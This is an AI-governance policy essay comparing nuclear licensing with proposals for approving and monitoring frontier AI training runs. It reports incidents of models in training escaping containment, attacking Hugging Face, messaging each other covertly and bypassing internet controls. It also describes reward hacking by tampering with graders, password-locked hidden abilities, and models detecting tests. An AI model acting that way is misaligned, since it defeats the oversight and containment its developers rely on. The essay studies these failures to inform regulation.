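If a company needed permission for each large training run, officials would know about a model even if the company never released it. Cole Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) describes such a system in detail. Most later proposals would give a regulator less information or less power, though the rules that Anthropic's Dario Amodei requested in November 2026 would also let the government block training.

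### Permission to train

Salvador borrows his procedure from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies each new type of aircraft before the manufacturer can sell it. He imagines a Federal AI Administration, possibly inside the Department of Energy, that would oversee any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

Contact would begin while the company was still in the early stages of designing the model. Its engineers and the agency's staff would informally discuss which features they could show to be safe and start work on tests for unfamiliar ones, much as a reactor developer does in pre-application engagement. The company would then report how much computation it planned to use. A model above the computation threshold would enter the formal process, and the agency could also include a model slightly below it if the design was unusual.

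The company would next apply for a training authorization. A board of independent machine learning experts and senior agency officials would review the application, which would contain:

- a full description of the model's architecture, training data and intended use;
- a timetable showing how much computation each stage of training would take;
- forecasts of the model's test scores at successive checkpoints, with margins of error;
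- safety measures strong enough for a model somewhat more capable than the forecast;
- proof that the data centers could protect the model from theft.

The forecasts matter most, because the safety and security measures depend on them. A company can make them by extending the trend from earlier or smaller models. It would have to pay for unnecessary protection if it forecast too much ability, and the board might interrupt the run if it forecast too little. Salvador thinks these opposing risks would push companies toward honest forecasts.

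Inspectors would visit during training, and the company would test the model at each checkpoint. If a score fell outside the margin, the company would have to revise its later forecasts and perhaps tighten security. The board could also stop the run. Salvador gives the example of a model that already matches the best existing ones a third of the way through training and is still improving fast. The board could also stop a run if it would not have authorized it based on the revised forecasts.

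This would work better for general ability than for a particular dangerous skill. Salvador accepts that some abilities appear suddenly and that current forecasting methods may miss them. The board would therefore get warnings mainly about abilities someone had thought to test.

While the model trained, the company and the agency would also agree on what the model must achieve before release and how the company would test it. The FAA settles these matters before it tests an aircraft, but Salvador would save time by settling them during the months of training. He wants requirements as testable as the FAA's, such as the rule that emergency lights stay bright enough for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing. The FAA also writes special conditions for new features, including 32 for the Airbus A380. An AI regulator could do the same if a checkpoint revealed something unexpected. For example,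 if the finished model was likely to browse the web by itself, the agency might require it to obey the files that specify where automated visitors may go on a website.

After training, the company would run the agreed tests and argue that the results met each requirement. Agency staff would have full access to the model and could repeat a secretly chosen sample of the tests. If the model failed, the company could change it and repeat many of the tests, or ask for approval of a narrower use. Any use outside the approved conditions would be illegal, including by the company's own employees. The agency could later suspend or revoke its approval.

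Salvador allows that a government might start with approval before release only, and add approval before training once models became more tempting to steal.

### Five hard problems

Salvador grades a dozen difficulties with this scheme. He calls five of them "deep", meaning that the scheme may not work without a lot more research.

One is illegal deployment, in which a company might use an unapproved model internally, or show the agency one model and deploy another. Researchers have built models that imitate a less capable one until someone enters a password, so a company could hide abilities even from a tester with access to the model itself. Salvador compares this to Volkswagen, which fitted 11 million vehicles with devices that cut emissions only during laboratory tests. US regulators found out when an employee defied instructions and told them, which is one reason Salvador wants stronger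 protection for whistleblowers.

Nobody can yet write a complete list of requirements that would make a frontier model safe to release, or reliably test for everything that would belong on it. A very specific list might also give a false impression of safety. Salvador therefore suggests that the first versions state broad principles, although an agency would find it harder to judge whether a company had met them.

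The computation threshold is also likely to go out of date. Gopher, which Salvador calls the best model of 2021, had 280 billion parameters, and a model with 7 billion outperformed it by late 2023. Lowering the threshold to keep up might bring in more applications than the agency could handle. Finally, delays could cause the United States to lose its lead in AI.

The missing requirements and tests seem the most serious of these problems, because an approval is only as good as the standard it applies. A government could find hidden models through inspections and informants, but it would still have to know what to look for in them. The scheme might be useful even before there is a settled standard for release, because an agency could check a company's security, compare its forecasts with its results, and interrupt a run that had gone far off course.

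Salvador supports the choice of the FAA by noting that US commercial aviation had only two deaths between 2010 and when he wrote. That figure leaves out the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in Indonesia and Ethiopia, which killed 346 people in an aircraft type the FAA had certified. Salvador does cite Boeing's concealment of unsafe systems from the FAA as a warning about fraud. AI developers would have more opportunity to mislead a regulator, because even their engineers do not fully understand how a model works.

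### From notice to approval

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes reaching a similar result in stages. Companies would first tell the government about planned frontier training runs, as President Biden's executive order then required. Later, they would have to submit an argument that the run was acceptably safe, with evidence about the model's expected abilities and risks, the company's security, and its testing plans. Independent assessors could comment on the argument. Eventually, a regulator might have to approve the run in advance, as regulators already do for rocket launches and certain high-risk biological experiments.

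Belfield would have the government halt training runs that companies had failed to report, but it could refuse a run as too dangerous only in the last stage. Moving slowly would let officials learn from several rounds of forecasts and results before they had to refuse any run. But each stage needs fresh political support, and President Trump's repeal of the reporting rule removed the only stage in place.

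Belfield pays more attention than Salvador to catching undeclared runs. Governments could restrict bulk sales of advanced chips to companies that accept oversight. Auditors could send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips in a data center. A chip that failed to answer in time might be busy with an unreported run. The auditor would learn whether a chip was in use but not what it was computing.

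He expects the burden to be small because only a few companies can do frontier runs, each once or twice a year, and they already assess risks internally. This argument was more convincing in 2024. In September 2026 OpenAI abandoned the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, less than a month after releasing GPT-6 Astra. According to the blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, it hoped to put the same base model through more rounds of reinforcement learning. A regulator that approved only pretraining would make one decision for several quite different models. If it approved every round of reinforcement learning, it would have to make many more decisions, much faster.

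### Safety cases for training

Belfield wants companies to submit a safety case, which operators of nuclear plants already prepare in many countries. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to development as well, so a company would have to explain why a model was safe enough to train. Because the model keeps changing during training, the company cannot argue from the behavior of a finished product. It has to rely much more on how it contains and monitors the model than it would for deployment.

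OpenAI published guidelines for this on 29 September 2026. In July, its AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, had broken out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Cheating sometimes earns a high score at that stage, so a model can learn to do it, for instance by tampering with the program that scores its work.

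OpenAI recommends training models so that cheating is not rewarded, by cleaning up the tasks and penalizing attempts to exploit them. Developers should also confine each model to a sealed computing environment and use checkpoints from the run to look for ways a model could escape. A monitoring system should watch what the model does and automatically pause the run if it detects something dangerous. The records should go into storage that nobody can edit, so that a model cannot alter them to hide what it did.

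Another recommendation is to hide the model's written reasoning from the automated graders. If a grader penalized suspicious reasoning, the model might learn to write innocent-sounding reasoning while behaving just as badly, and the monitors would lose one of their best sources of evidence.

The guidelines also cover decision-making. IT-Online's *Tech giants raise the AI safety bar* (2026) lists a review of dissenting views before the run, formal approvals, audits, and the ability to return to an earlier checkpoint. OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and doubted that it could yet make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new abilities emerge as models improve.

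By November, OpenAI was describing safety cases as part of its process. Frontier models now train without live internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and again before release. An internal safety group, overseen by a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, may examine these decisions. OpenAI can stop its own training runs this way and has paused some, but a regulator would receive no information and have no say.

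OpenAI's reviewers work for the company or sit on its foundation's board, which makes the safety case much less useful as a check. A safety case helps most when someone who does not want the project to go ahead can look for weak steps in the argument. Still, if OpenAI writes down its reasoning as a safety case, a regulator could later ask for the document.

In an essay on 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI should exceed human abilities. They also wanted companies to prove that they had adequate safeguards each time a model was about to pass a set level. The essay left open who would enforce the limits and what role governments would play, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

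OpenAI would define the levels partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. A company can calculate perplexity at any checkpoint, which makes it practical for oversight during training. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that results are hard to compare between companies and do not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published figures also come from internal code, which outsiders cannot check. A regulator might use perplexity to see when pretraining had produced a much stronger model, but it would be a poor guide to what had been added by reinforcement learning, the stage that OpenAI's own training guidelines are about.

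### Evaluators inside the company

On 12 September Amodei proposed that AI companies give independent evaluators the same access as employees. The evaluators would check whether a company followed its safety practices, report incidents, and examine a model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Anthropic committed to doing this and that Altman said OpenAI would too.

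On 16 November, OpenAI signed its first agreements with four AI safety organizations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, describes the terms. Depending on the assessment, the evaluators can see checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and can talk to the engineers who did the work. Goodfire will study models' internal workings to help monitor training runs.

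Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, who will test four claims:

- training did not reward models for working against their developers;
- rigorous tests do not provoke such behavior;
- no model has tried it during internal use;
- OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning behind it.

These claims are well chosen because each could be false, and Apollo would have the material to show it. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo may not publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

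The blogger welcomes the agreements but argues, it seems correctly, that they fall short of what Altman promised. An employee can pursue a concern about any part of the work and may stay for years, while these evaluators work on set questions, and Apollo's team leaves after four months. OpenAI presented the agreements as a way to meet its commitments under the White House Accord, which is less demanding than Altman's pledge.

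Even so, the evaluators may learn more about OpenAI's training than any US regulator now can. But they cannot stop a training run, and neither the pledge nor the agreements give a government agency the right to hear from them directly. Officials might learn of a serious finding only from a published report, months after the company had trained the model and begun using it.

MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* describes Senator Maria Cantwell's October proposal, under which government and independent experts would test models continuously and developers would have to give them the access they needed. Independent auditors would confirm before release that a company had met federal standards. Because the audits are tied to release, it is less clear what would happen if testers found a serious problem halfway through training.

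### A power to stop a run

Amodei's position changed quickly in 2026. In June he cited the FAA and wanted a government agency to be able to block or withdraw unsafe models. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that the rules Anthropic proposed would have covered companies that trained models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion a year on AI research. The inspection would have come before release, like Salvador's final approval.

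On 30 November he asked for contact much earlier. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets out his five principles for a law:

- Companies would assess a model's risks when they began training it, when employees began using it, and before release.
- A government agency, or outsiders it had approved, would test models and audit companies. The agency could block training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable.
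- Independent evaluators would have access close to an employee's.
- A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one, and the agency could extend the wait.
- A model that reached a given level of ability would need matching safeguards, or the agency could halt its training or deployment.

The waiting period addresses recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their successors with little or no human involvement. Researchers would have time to study each model before it helped build another. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that Amodei compared the delay to a control rod, which slows a reactor's chain reaction. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. During that time, its staff may use a new model for safety and security research but not to make the next model more capable.

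The company also postponed pretraining of its next model from November to January, while smaller research projects continued. This shows that a leading developer can delay a large run without stopping its research. The company said no safety incident had caused the delay, and that it would wait longer if its security and alignment work was not ready. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, which helps explain why he wants a law that would also bind his competitors.

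Amodei's principles leave the agency with the hardest part of the job, which is deciding whether to block a training run before there is a model to test. Officials would have to rely on forecasts and the behavior of earlier models. Amodei wants clear procedures for blocking a run but has not said how much evidence the agency would need. If the agency had to prove that the future model would be dangerous, it could rarely act in time. Requiring the company to prove that the run was safe would be close to Salvador's training authorization.

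Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. Under the bill, outside organizations licensed by the Commerce Department would review companies' practices, and the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict development that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The secretary could therefore stop a training run, but a company would not need permission to begin one. Unlike the NRC in the Oklo case, the secretary would apparently need evidence of danger and could not act just because a company had left questions unanswered.

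Another bill from July, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers to keep a working way to shut their systems down, without which an order to stop a training run would have little effect.

| Proposal | What officials would see | When | Could they stop a run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salvador | Design, forecasts and security plans, then checkpoint results and the finished model | From early planning | Yes, before or during training |
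| Belfield | Notice of a run, and later a safety argument | Before training | Yes, once the law required approval |
| Amodei's principles of November 2026 | Results of mandatory tests and audits | From the start of training | Yes |
| FRONTIER Act | Incident reports and published plans, with outside reviews | At no fixed point in training | Yes, for an imminent catastrophic risk |
| Cantwell's framework | Results of continuous tests, and reports of risks and incidents | Continuously, with audits before release | Not specified |
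| OpenAI's capability limits | Not specified | Before a model passes each limit | Not specified |
| Embedded evaluators at OpenAI | Published reports | After an assessment | No |
| OpenAI's training safety cases | Nothing | Never | No |

Some members of Congress think these proposals are too weak. Representative Ro Khanna wants to ban self-improving AI and make companies criminally liable for harm, according to The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026). Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw superintelligence permanently. Amodei replies that a halt is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

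Regulators would still need contact with AI companies during training if superintelligence were banned. Casar and Sanders would define superintelligence partly as AI that can match or exceed human cognitive performance. Someone would have to test unfinished models to learn whether a company was approaching that level, and would need forecasts to know when to test.

None of these bills had become law by early December. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a possible floor vote in December. Trahan's office said the act would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. Amodei wants a federal minimum that states can exceed in many areas. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and promised closer scrutiny of AI companies. However,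 *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that some incoming committee leaders were already resisting a special panel on AI because it would take work away from them.

### Legal limits on approval

An agency would almost certainly need a new law to require approval for AI training. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency must point to clear authorization from Congress when it claims a power of great economic and political importance. An agency that tried to license AI training under an old statute about trade or standards would probably fail this test. It would pass more easily if Congress explicitly gave it the power, as the Atomic Energy Act did for reactors.

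Congress would also need to define the regulator's authority carefully. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means instead of accepting an agency's reasonable reading. But it recognized that Congress may deliberately leave an agency room for judgment with words such as "reasonable". A law could therefore let an AI regulator decide which safeguards are adequate, though it would be safer to grant that power explicitly and list the grounds for stopping a run.

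Even with that authority, the agency would have to explain how the evidence supports each refusal, or a court could strike it down as arbitrary. This might be difficult if the evidence were a disputed forecast about a model that did not exist yet. Checkpoint results would give the agency stronger evidence, so it might find a pause during training easier to defend than a refusal before training begins.

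Companies could also rely on the First Amendment's protection of speech. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel ruled that the government could not require a mathematician to get a license before publishing encryption source code. The court later withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the court issued a new decision. Another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that source code is protected speech, but that judges should also consider what the code can do.

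A model's parameters are a weaker example of speech than source code, since programmers write code partly for other people to read and nobody can read billions of parameters. Training is weaker still, because a company adjusting parameters on its own computers has not yet communicated anything to anyone. Rules about theft, containment or the ability to carry out cyberattacks also have little to do with a model's opinions. Salvador's requirements for release would be easier to challenge because they would cover bias and misinformation as well as catastrophic harm. A court would have good reason to distrust a federal agency that could keep a model off the market because it disliked the model's answers about politics.

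If judges treated approval of a model as a restriction on speech, the approval procedure would matter as much as the standard for approval. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required a film censor to decide within a short, fixed time and, to block a film, to go to court promptly and prove its case. A board that could pause training indefinitely would fail that test, and a waiting period that an agency could keep extending might too.

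## Reactor review and AI training compared stage by stage

If Congress passed a law that survived these challenges in court, the new regulator would still need a working procedure. The NRC already has a step for most of what such a regulator would want to do, and several of these steps suit AI training quite well. Timing is harder, because reactor reviews are slow and a model can cause harm long before the model is finished.

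### Matching the steps

| Reactor procedure | Possible counterpart in AI training | Closest thing in place by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory engagement plan | Notice of a planned training run | The EU's notice requirement |
| White paper | Nonbinding comments on a containment plan or a draft test | Asking the NSA whether a model will be covered |
| Topical report | Approval of a test method for use on several models | No formal equivalent |
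| Construction permit | Permission to begin training | No formal equivalent |
| ITAAC | Conditions agreed in advance and checked at checkpoints | Companies' own safety policies |
| Operating license | Permission to release | Voluntary government testing before release |

An engagement plan would be easy to copy for AI training. The AI company would tell the regulator how much computation it planned to use, when it would test checkpoints, and which features of the model were new. The regulator could then assign people who understood those features. Reactor developers write such plans voluntarily because they will need a license later and want to avoid surprises. An AI company that needs no license has much less reason to volunteer, so the plan would probably have to be compulsory.

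White papers would suit questions such as how to isolate a model from the internet. The NRC usually takes three to four months to comment on one, but the staff work takes only 100 to 150 hours, which two people could do in about two weeks. Most of the remaining time is presumably spent on waiting, meetings and redrafting, so a regulator with enough staff could answer much faster.

A topical report would let a company get a test method approved once and use it on several models. The NRC tied its approval of Kairos's design criteria to five features of the reactor, and a test of hacking ability would need similar limits, which might specify the tools the model can use, how long it can work on each task, and the score above which the test no longer separates strong models from very strong ones. But it is much harder to check whether a model is performing at its full ability than whether a reactor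 uses molten salt, and a test that worked on one model may fail on the next because the new model detects that it is being tested.

ITAAC would become conditions the company has to meet at each checkpoint. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that the company policies it compared already call for tests during training and set conditions for when the company should halt development because its safeguards are inadequate. However, the companies wrote these conditions themselves and can revise them, whereas Vogtle's owner needed a license amendment to change an ITAAC.

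Model release, the apparent counterpart to an operating license, is the worst match in the table. The NRC issues the license before anyone loads fuel, and so before the reactor can hurt anyone. By the time a company releases a model, employees may have used it for months, and it may have been running code on the company's computers since the start of reinforcement learning. If the license is supposed to come before the danger, its counterpart should be permission to give the model tools during training.

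### An invented eight-month run

A hypothetical company trains a model from 1 January to 31 August, spending four months on pretraining and four on reinforcement learning. It lets employees use the model from 1 July and hopes to release it in September. The dates and test scores in this example are also invented, but the review times come from the reactor cases.

| Review | Time it took | Answer if the clock started on 1 January |
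|---|---|---|
| NRC finding that Vogtle 3 met its ITAAC | 5 days | 6 January |
| Fastest license amendment at Vogtle | 52 days | 22 February |
| Typical white paper | 3 to 4 months | 1 April to 1 May |
| Average license amendment at Vogtle | 223 days | 12 August |
| TVA's construction permit, from docketing | 14 months | March of the next year |
| Kairos's design criteria report | Nearly 18 months | June of the next year |

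On the NRC's timelines, comments on a white paper would arrive as reinforcement learning began. TVA's permit was the fastest of the three in 2026, but an AI company whose review took that long would get permission to train six months after it had finished training. The five-day finding is less encouraging than it looks because it followed years of inspections.

The company could avoid some of the delay by starting earlier. In September, when it reserves computing hardware, it could notify the regulator of the run and submit a white paper on containment, so that it has comments by January. Getting a test of hacking ability approved in time would be harder. At the speed of the Kairos review, the company would have to submit the test method 18 months before the run. If each of its runs takes eight months, it would be designing the test on models two generations older than the one it wants to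 train.

Suppose the approved test has 200 hacking tasks. The company forecasts that the model will solve 20 percent of them after pretraining, and agrees to move the run to more isolated computers if it solves more than 30 percent. At the end of April the model solves 62 tasks, or 31 percent. If the tasks are a random sample of the hacking problems that matter, the model's true success rate could easily be anywhere from 25 to 37 percent, and the company might argue that the model has not crossed the limit. The agreement should therefore state in advance that the measured score will determine whether the run moves, or require a longer test when the result is close. Loosely worded inspections, tests, analyses, and acceptance criteria (ITAAC) caused similar trouble at the Vogtle nuclear plant.

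In June the company wants to add tasks on which several copies of the model work together. If every such change needed the regulator's approval, and approval took as long as the average Vogtle amendment, the training run would end before the approval came. Under a rule like the one for Tier 2 of the AP1000 document, the company could make most changes on the basis of its own evaluation. It would need approval only for changes that gave the model new tools, wider network access, or a way to communicate with other copies. The June change would need approval because it lets copies communicate, and the regulator would have to answer within days.

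Before January, the regulator could settle who has the power to stop the run, how the company will contain the model and protect it from theft, which tests it will use, and which scores require a pause. It could also have skilled hackers, or an earlier model, attack the containment system. It could not yet know what the new model will be able to do, whether the model will try to cheat, whether the safeguards planned for its release will work, or whether the list of tests is complete. A forecast could only narrow down what the model will be able to do.

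Construction permits leave major questions open too, but a reactor without fuel is harmless while the NRC waits for the answers.

### When the danger begins

Two incidents at OpenAI in 2026 show that a model in training can do harm. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the July attack on Hugging Face to training runs that started in May and June. On 12 May an agent left a message for other agents in a software service they shared, although most of them were supposed to work alone. On 26 May an agent used the same service to reach the internet. The July attack happened during a test of hacking ability. The model mainly responsible was for internal research and OpenAI did not intend to release it, so a rule that required permission only for release would not have applied to it.

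Conditions at checkpoints might have helped. OpenAI later found that during a training run that contributed to this model, agents had increasingly searched for hidden files and probed system settings, and that the training had reinforced this behavior. But the company found the trend with monitors it had improved after the attack, when it knew what to look for. A regulator might not have thought to ask for that measurement in April.

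A team at OpenAI noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access in late May, but the managers who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant the messages were. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI "missed and failed to act on several warning signs". An inspector who could talk to both groups might have made the connection. The research groups METR and Redwood Research investigated afterwards, but OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That excluded the weeks of training in which the behavior began. A regulator with the power to inspect would not have to accept such a limit.

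The second incident happened on 20 September, during a training run. An agent that was supposed to search only a stored copy of the web found a gap in the network controls and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, OpenAI's safety case had relied on the assumptions that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch it if it did.

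OpenAI's monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). The run should then have stopped automatically, but it kept going. Staff were unsure whether it should have stopped, so they ended it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. In August, OpenAI said that when its monitors raised a top-priority alert, teams should pause the activity unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. If that rule covered the September alert, staff missed its deadline by about two hours.

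OpenAI's safety case was useful even though it was wrong. Because the company had written down its assumptions, it could see that its argument no longer held, and it paused training, tests and tool use for its most capable models. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) recommends defining a reportable incident in much the same way, as any event that invalidates a safety case or weakens one of its claims. A regulator could adopt that definition without having to predict every kind of failure.

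No agency could have decided whether to stop these runs in the time available. The NRC doesn't shut down reactors in an emergency either. It approves the automatic equipment and operating procedures beforehand, and its inspectors check them. An AI regulator could likewise test a company's shutdown system before a run and decide after an incident whether training may resume. OpenAI's shutdown system failed in September, so testing it beforehand would have been worthwhile.

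A regulator that ran its own tests on AI models would also need to contain them well. OpenAI reported in August that GPT-5.6 Sol had taken two unsanctioned actions involving outside services during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute had not told the agents exactly how they could use the internet, and identified this as a possible cause. NRC reviewers mostly read documents and calculations, so their review does not add to the risk from the reactor.

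### Criteria, speed and staff

Engineers choose how many pumps a reactor has and how thick its walls are, then test whether the finished plant behaves as they calculated. AI developers choose the data, computation and training tasks, but they have to test the model to find out what it can do. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 20 July 2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. The model failed in new ways that existing tests had missed, so OpenAI paused access and wrote new tests based on the failures.

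Reactor developers also encounter surprises, as NuScale did with boron. But once someone described that problem, engineers could calculate where the boron would go and propose holes in a wall to move it. AI developers can retrain a model that misbehaves, but they cannot yet show by calculation that the retraining has worked in every situation. In the September incident, the agent misbehaved even though, according to OpenAI, the scoring system in training already penalized that behavior correctly.

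AI has no agreed acceptance criteria. The NRC has no number for "adequate protection" either, but it has radiation dose limits, engineering codes, and a benchmark for the yearly chance of core damage. It can compare a design with that benchmark because engineers know roughly how often valves and pumps fail. Nobody has comparable failure rates for a model that is still changing. Until someone does, an AI regulator would have to rely on something like design acceptance criteria, despite their weakness with software.

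The speed of change also makes issue finality a poor fit. Westinghouse's renewed certification of the AP1000 runs through 2066, while OpenAI had planned a successor to GPT-6 Astra within weeks of releasing it. If a regulator treated its findings about a model as settled, a few more weeks of reinforcement learning could make them wrong. The regulator could give longer approval to things that change less, such as a data center's defenses against theft. Even then, the approval should cover only models below a stated level of hacking ability. OpenAI had tested and validated an isolated environment, but in July its agents escaped by combining previously unknown flaws.

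NRC staff estimated that reviewing TVA's permit application would take 16,500 hours. Fitting that work into the four months of pretraining in the invented example would take nearly 30 full-time reviewers for one model. If five companies each trained two models a year, reviewing them all would take 165,000 hours, slightly less than the NRC's average for a single design certification. At the NRC's full 2025 rate, this would cost about $52 million a year, or five times CAISI's budget. An AI review might need far more or fewer hours than TVA's, but the federal government could afford a program of about this size. Recruiting reviewers would be harder, because the companies under review want the same engineers and can usually pay them more.

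### Whether nuclear power is the right comparison

Stix and her colleagues at Apollo Research studied how US agencies regulate dangerous products before the products go on sale. They left nuclear power out of their main comparison because threats from test reactors are "usually more localized" than those from a toxic chemical that gets into air and water. They wanted examples of harm that spreads far and fast and is hard to undo, so they chose dangerous microbes and toxins, new chemicals, and new pesticides.

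This is a reasonable objection to using reactors as a guide to the size or spread of AI accidents. In July, agents that started inside OpenAI ran code on dozens of another company's servers. It is a weaker objection to copying the NRC's procedure, for reasons Stix and colleagues give in an appendix. Developers build test reactors for research and do not sell electricity from them, yet they still need a construction permit and an operating license, and must accept NRC inspections. The NRC's authority begins with building and running a reactor, whether or not there are any sales, whereas AI rules that depend on release do not cover building or running a model before then.

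The US rules on dangerous microbes and toxins may offer a better model for containment. Before a laboratory can possess certain of these materials, it must register, submit plans for security, biosafety and incident response, and undergo a security risk assessment. The government judges whether the laboratory can handle dangerous material, so it does not need to predict what an experiment will find. An AI regulator could similarly license facilities and staff, which change more slowly than the models.

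*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) calls nuclear energy "the most direct parallel" to frontier AI. This seems to contradict Apollo, but the paper compares nuclear energy with aviation software, healthcare and cybersecurity, none of which was in Apollo's main comparison, and it focuses mainly on who should pay for a catastrophe. According to both papers, danger can begin before a company releases anything. *Catastrophic Liability* also cites research on Japan before the Fukushima accident, where formal compliance allowed officials and companies to overlook "uncomfortable knowledge". OpenAI's unheeded warnings in May are a small example of the same problem, which more paperwork would not necessarily have fixed.

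*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) surveys 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Most concern weapons, treaties or the early atomic age. Papers on domestic safety regulation, including the NRC, are newer and fairly optimistic. They tend to recommend adapting the reactor model, for example by letting private auditors check a company's management while a public body tests the most dangerous AI abilities. Hatz's main finding is that a comparison can be useful even where the two technologies differ, because it can supply concepts, widen the options people consider, or show what would not work.

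The 18-month topical report in the invented example is useful in that last sense. But the survey cannot show that nuclear regulation would work for AI. Hatz included only works that examined a nuclear case or theory in some depth and made recommendations for AI, so the survey probably underrepresents people who dismissed the comparison in a few paragraphs.

### The charge that the NRC blocked nuclear power

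Blake Scholl, founder of the supersonic aircraft company Boom, accuses the NRC of blocking nuclear power. If he is right, a similar agency might make AI safer mainly by preventing companies from building it.

The reactor cases don't support the charge in that form. The NRC has certified seven designs, but six of them have produced no working plants in the United States. Rising construction costs ended NuScale's project in Utah, and the NRC had not refused it anything.

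Scholl has a better case if he means that regulation discouraged companies from trying. NuScale says it spent more than half a billion dollars on its first application. Costs like that must have deterred some companies from applying, and those companies do not appear in any list of approvals. The NRC also accepted that it had made parts of NuScale's review slower than necessary. It is hard to say how many reactors the United States lost this way, because nobody can observe the plants that companies would have proposed under different rules.

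Delay would do more damage in AI than in nuclear power. A reactor design approved a year late is still worth building because the plant may run for decades, but a model that arrives a year late will probably be obsolete, so a regulator could in effect ban it by delaying approval. That is a good argument for short deadlines and for limiting advance approval to a few questions the regulator can answer quickly. It is not a reason to skip those questions, because the incidents of July and September also happened within weeks.

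### Peer review after Three Mile Island

In a September 2026 L.A. Times article, David Victor, a professor of public policy at the University of California, San Diego, recommends that AI companies copy a different part of the nuclear industry, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. The industry created the institute after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. Nuclear companies realized that one firm's bad performance could destroy public confidence in all of them, so their experts began inspecting one another's plants through the institute. Victor discloses that he sits on its advisory board.

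Victor separates two jobs that regulators do. One is to learn about new risks and teach companies how to avoid the worst of them, and the other is to impose binding rules and punish companies that break them. He assigns the first job to the institute, which he credits with making nuclear plants both safer and more profitable. He thinks reviewers who don't know what to look for can be worse than none, and that the industry had the best experts. He sees Amodei's embedded evaluators as a similar idea that lacks the necessary independence.

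Peer review would suit some of the problems at OpenAI. In July, one team's warning did not reach the people who needed it. In September, staff were unsure whether a run should have stopped. Experienced engineers from other companies might notice weaknesses like these quickly, and a company might speak more openly to them than to an agency that could fine it.

The institute supplemented the NRC's oversight. Its members already needed federal licenses, and the NRC could shut their plants. Victor writes that self-regulation works partly because companies fear stricter government rules, and that the government seems to have lost its ability to intervene credibly in AI. By his account, AI lacks one of the conditions that made the institute effective. He hopes fear of disaster will be enough to bring the companies together, but doubts that any incident so far has been serious enough.

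AI companies also have more to hide from one another than electric utilities did. In 1979 most US utilities had local monopolies, so they lost little by showing a distant utility how they ran a plant. Victor concedes that AI companies would be reluctant to lend key employees or expose trade secrets. He suggests that the new body hire its own engineers, and believes enough good ones are worried about AI to staff it. That would help protect trade secrets, but the reviewers would no longer be peers from other companies, and they would need regular access to training runs to keep their knowledge current.

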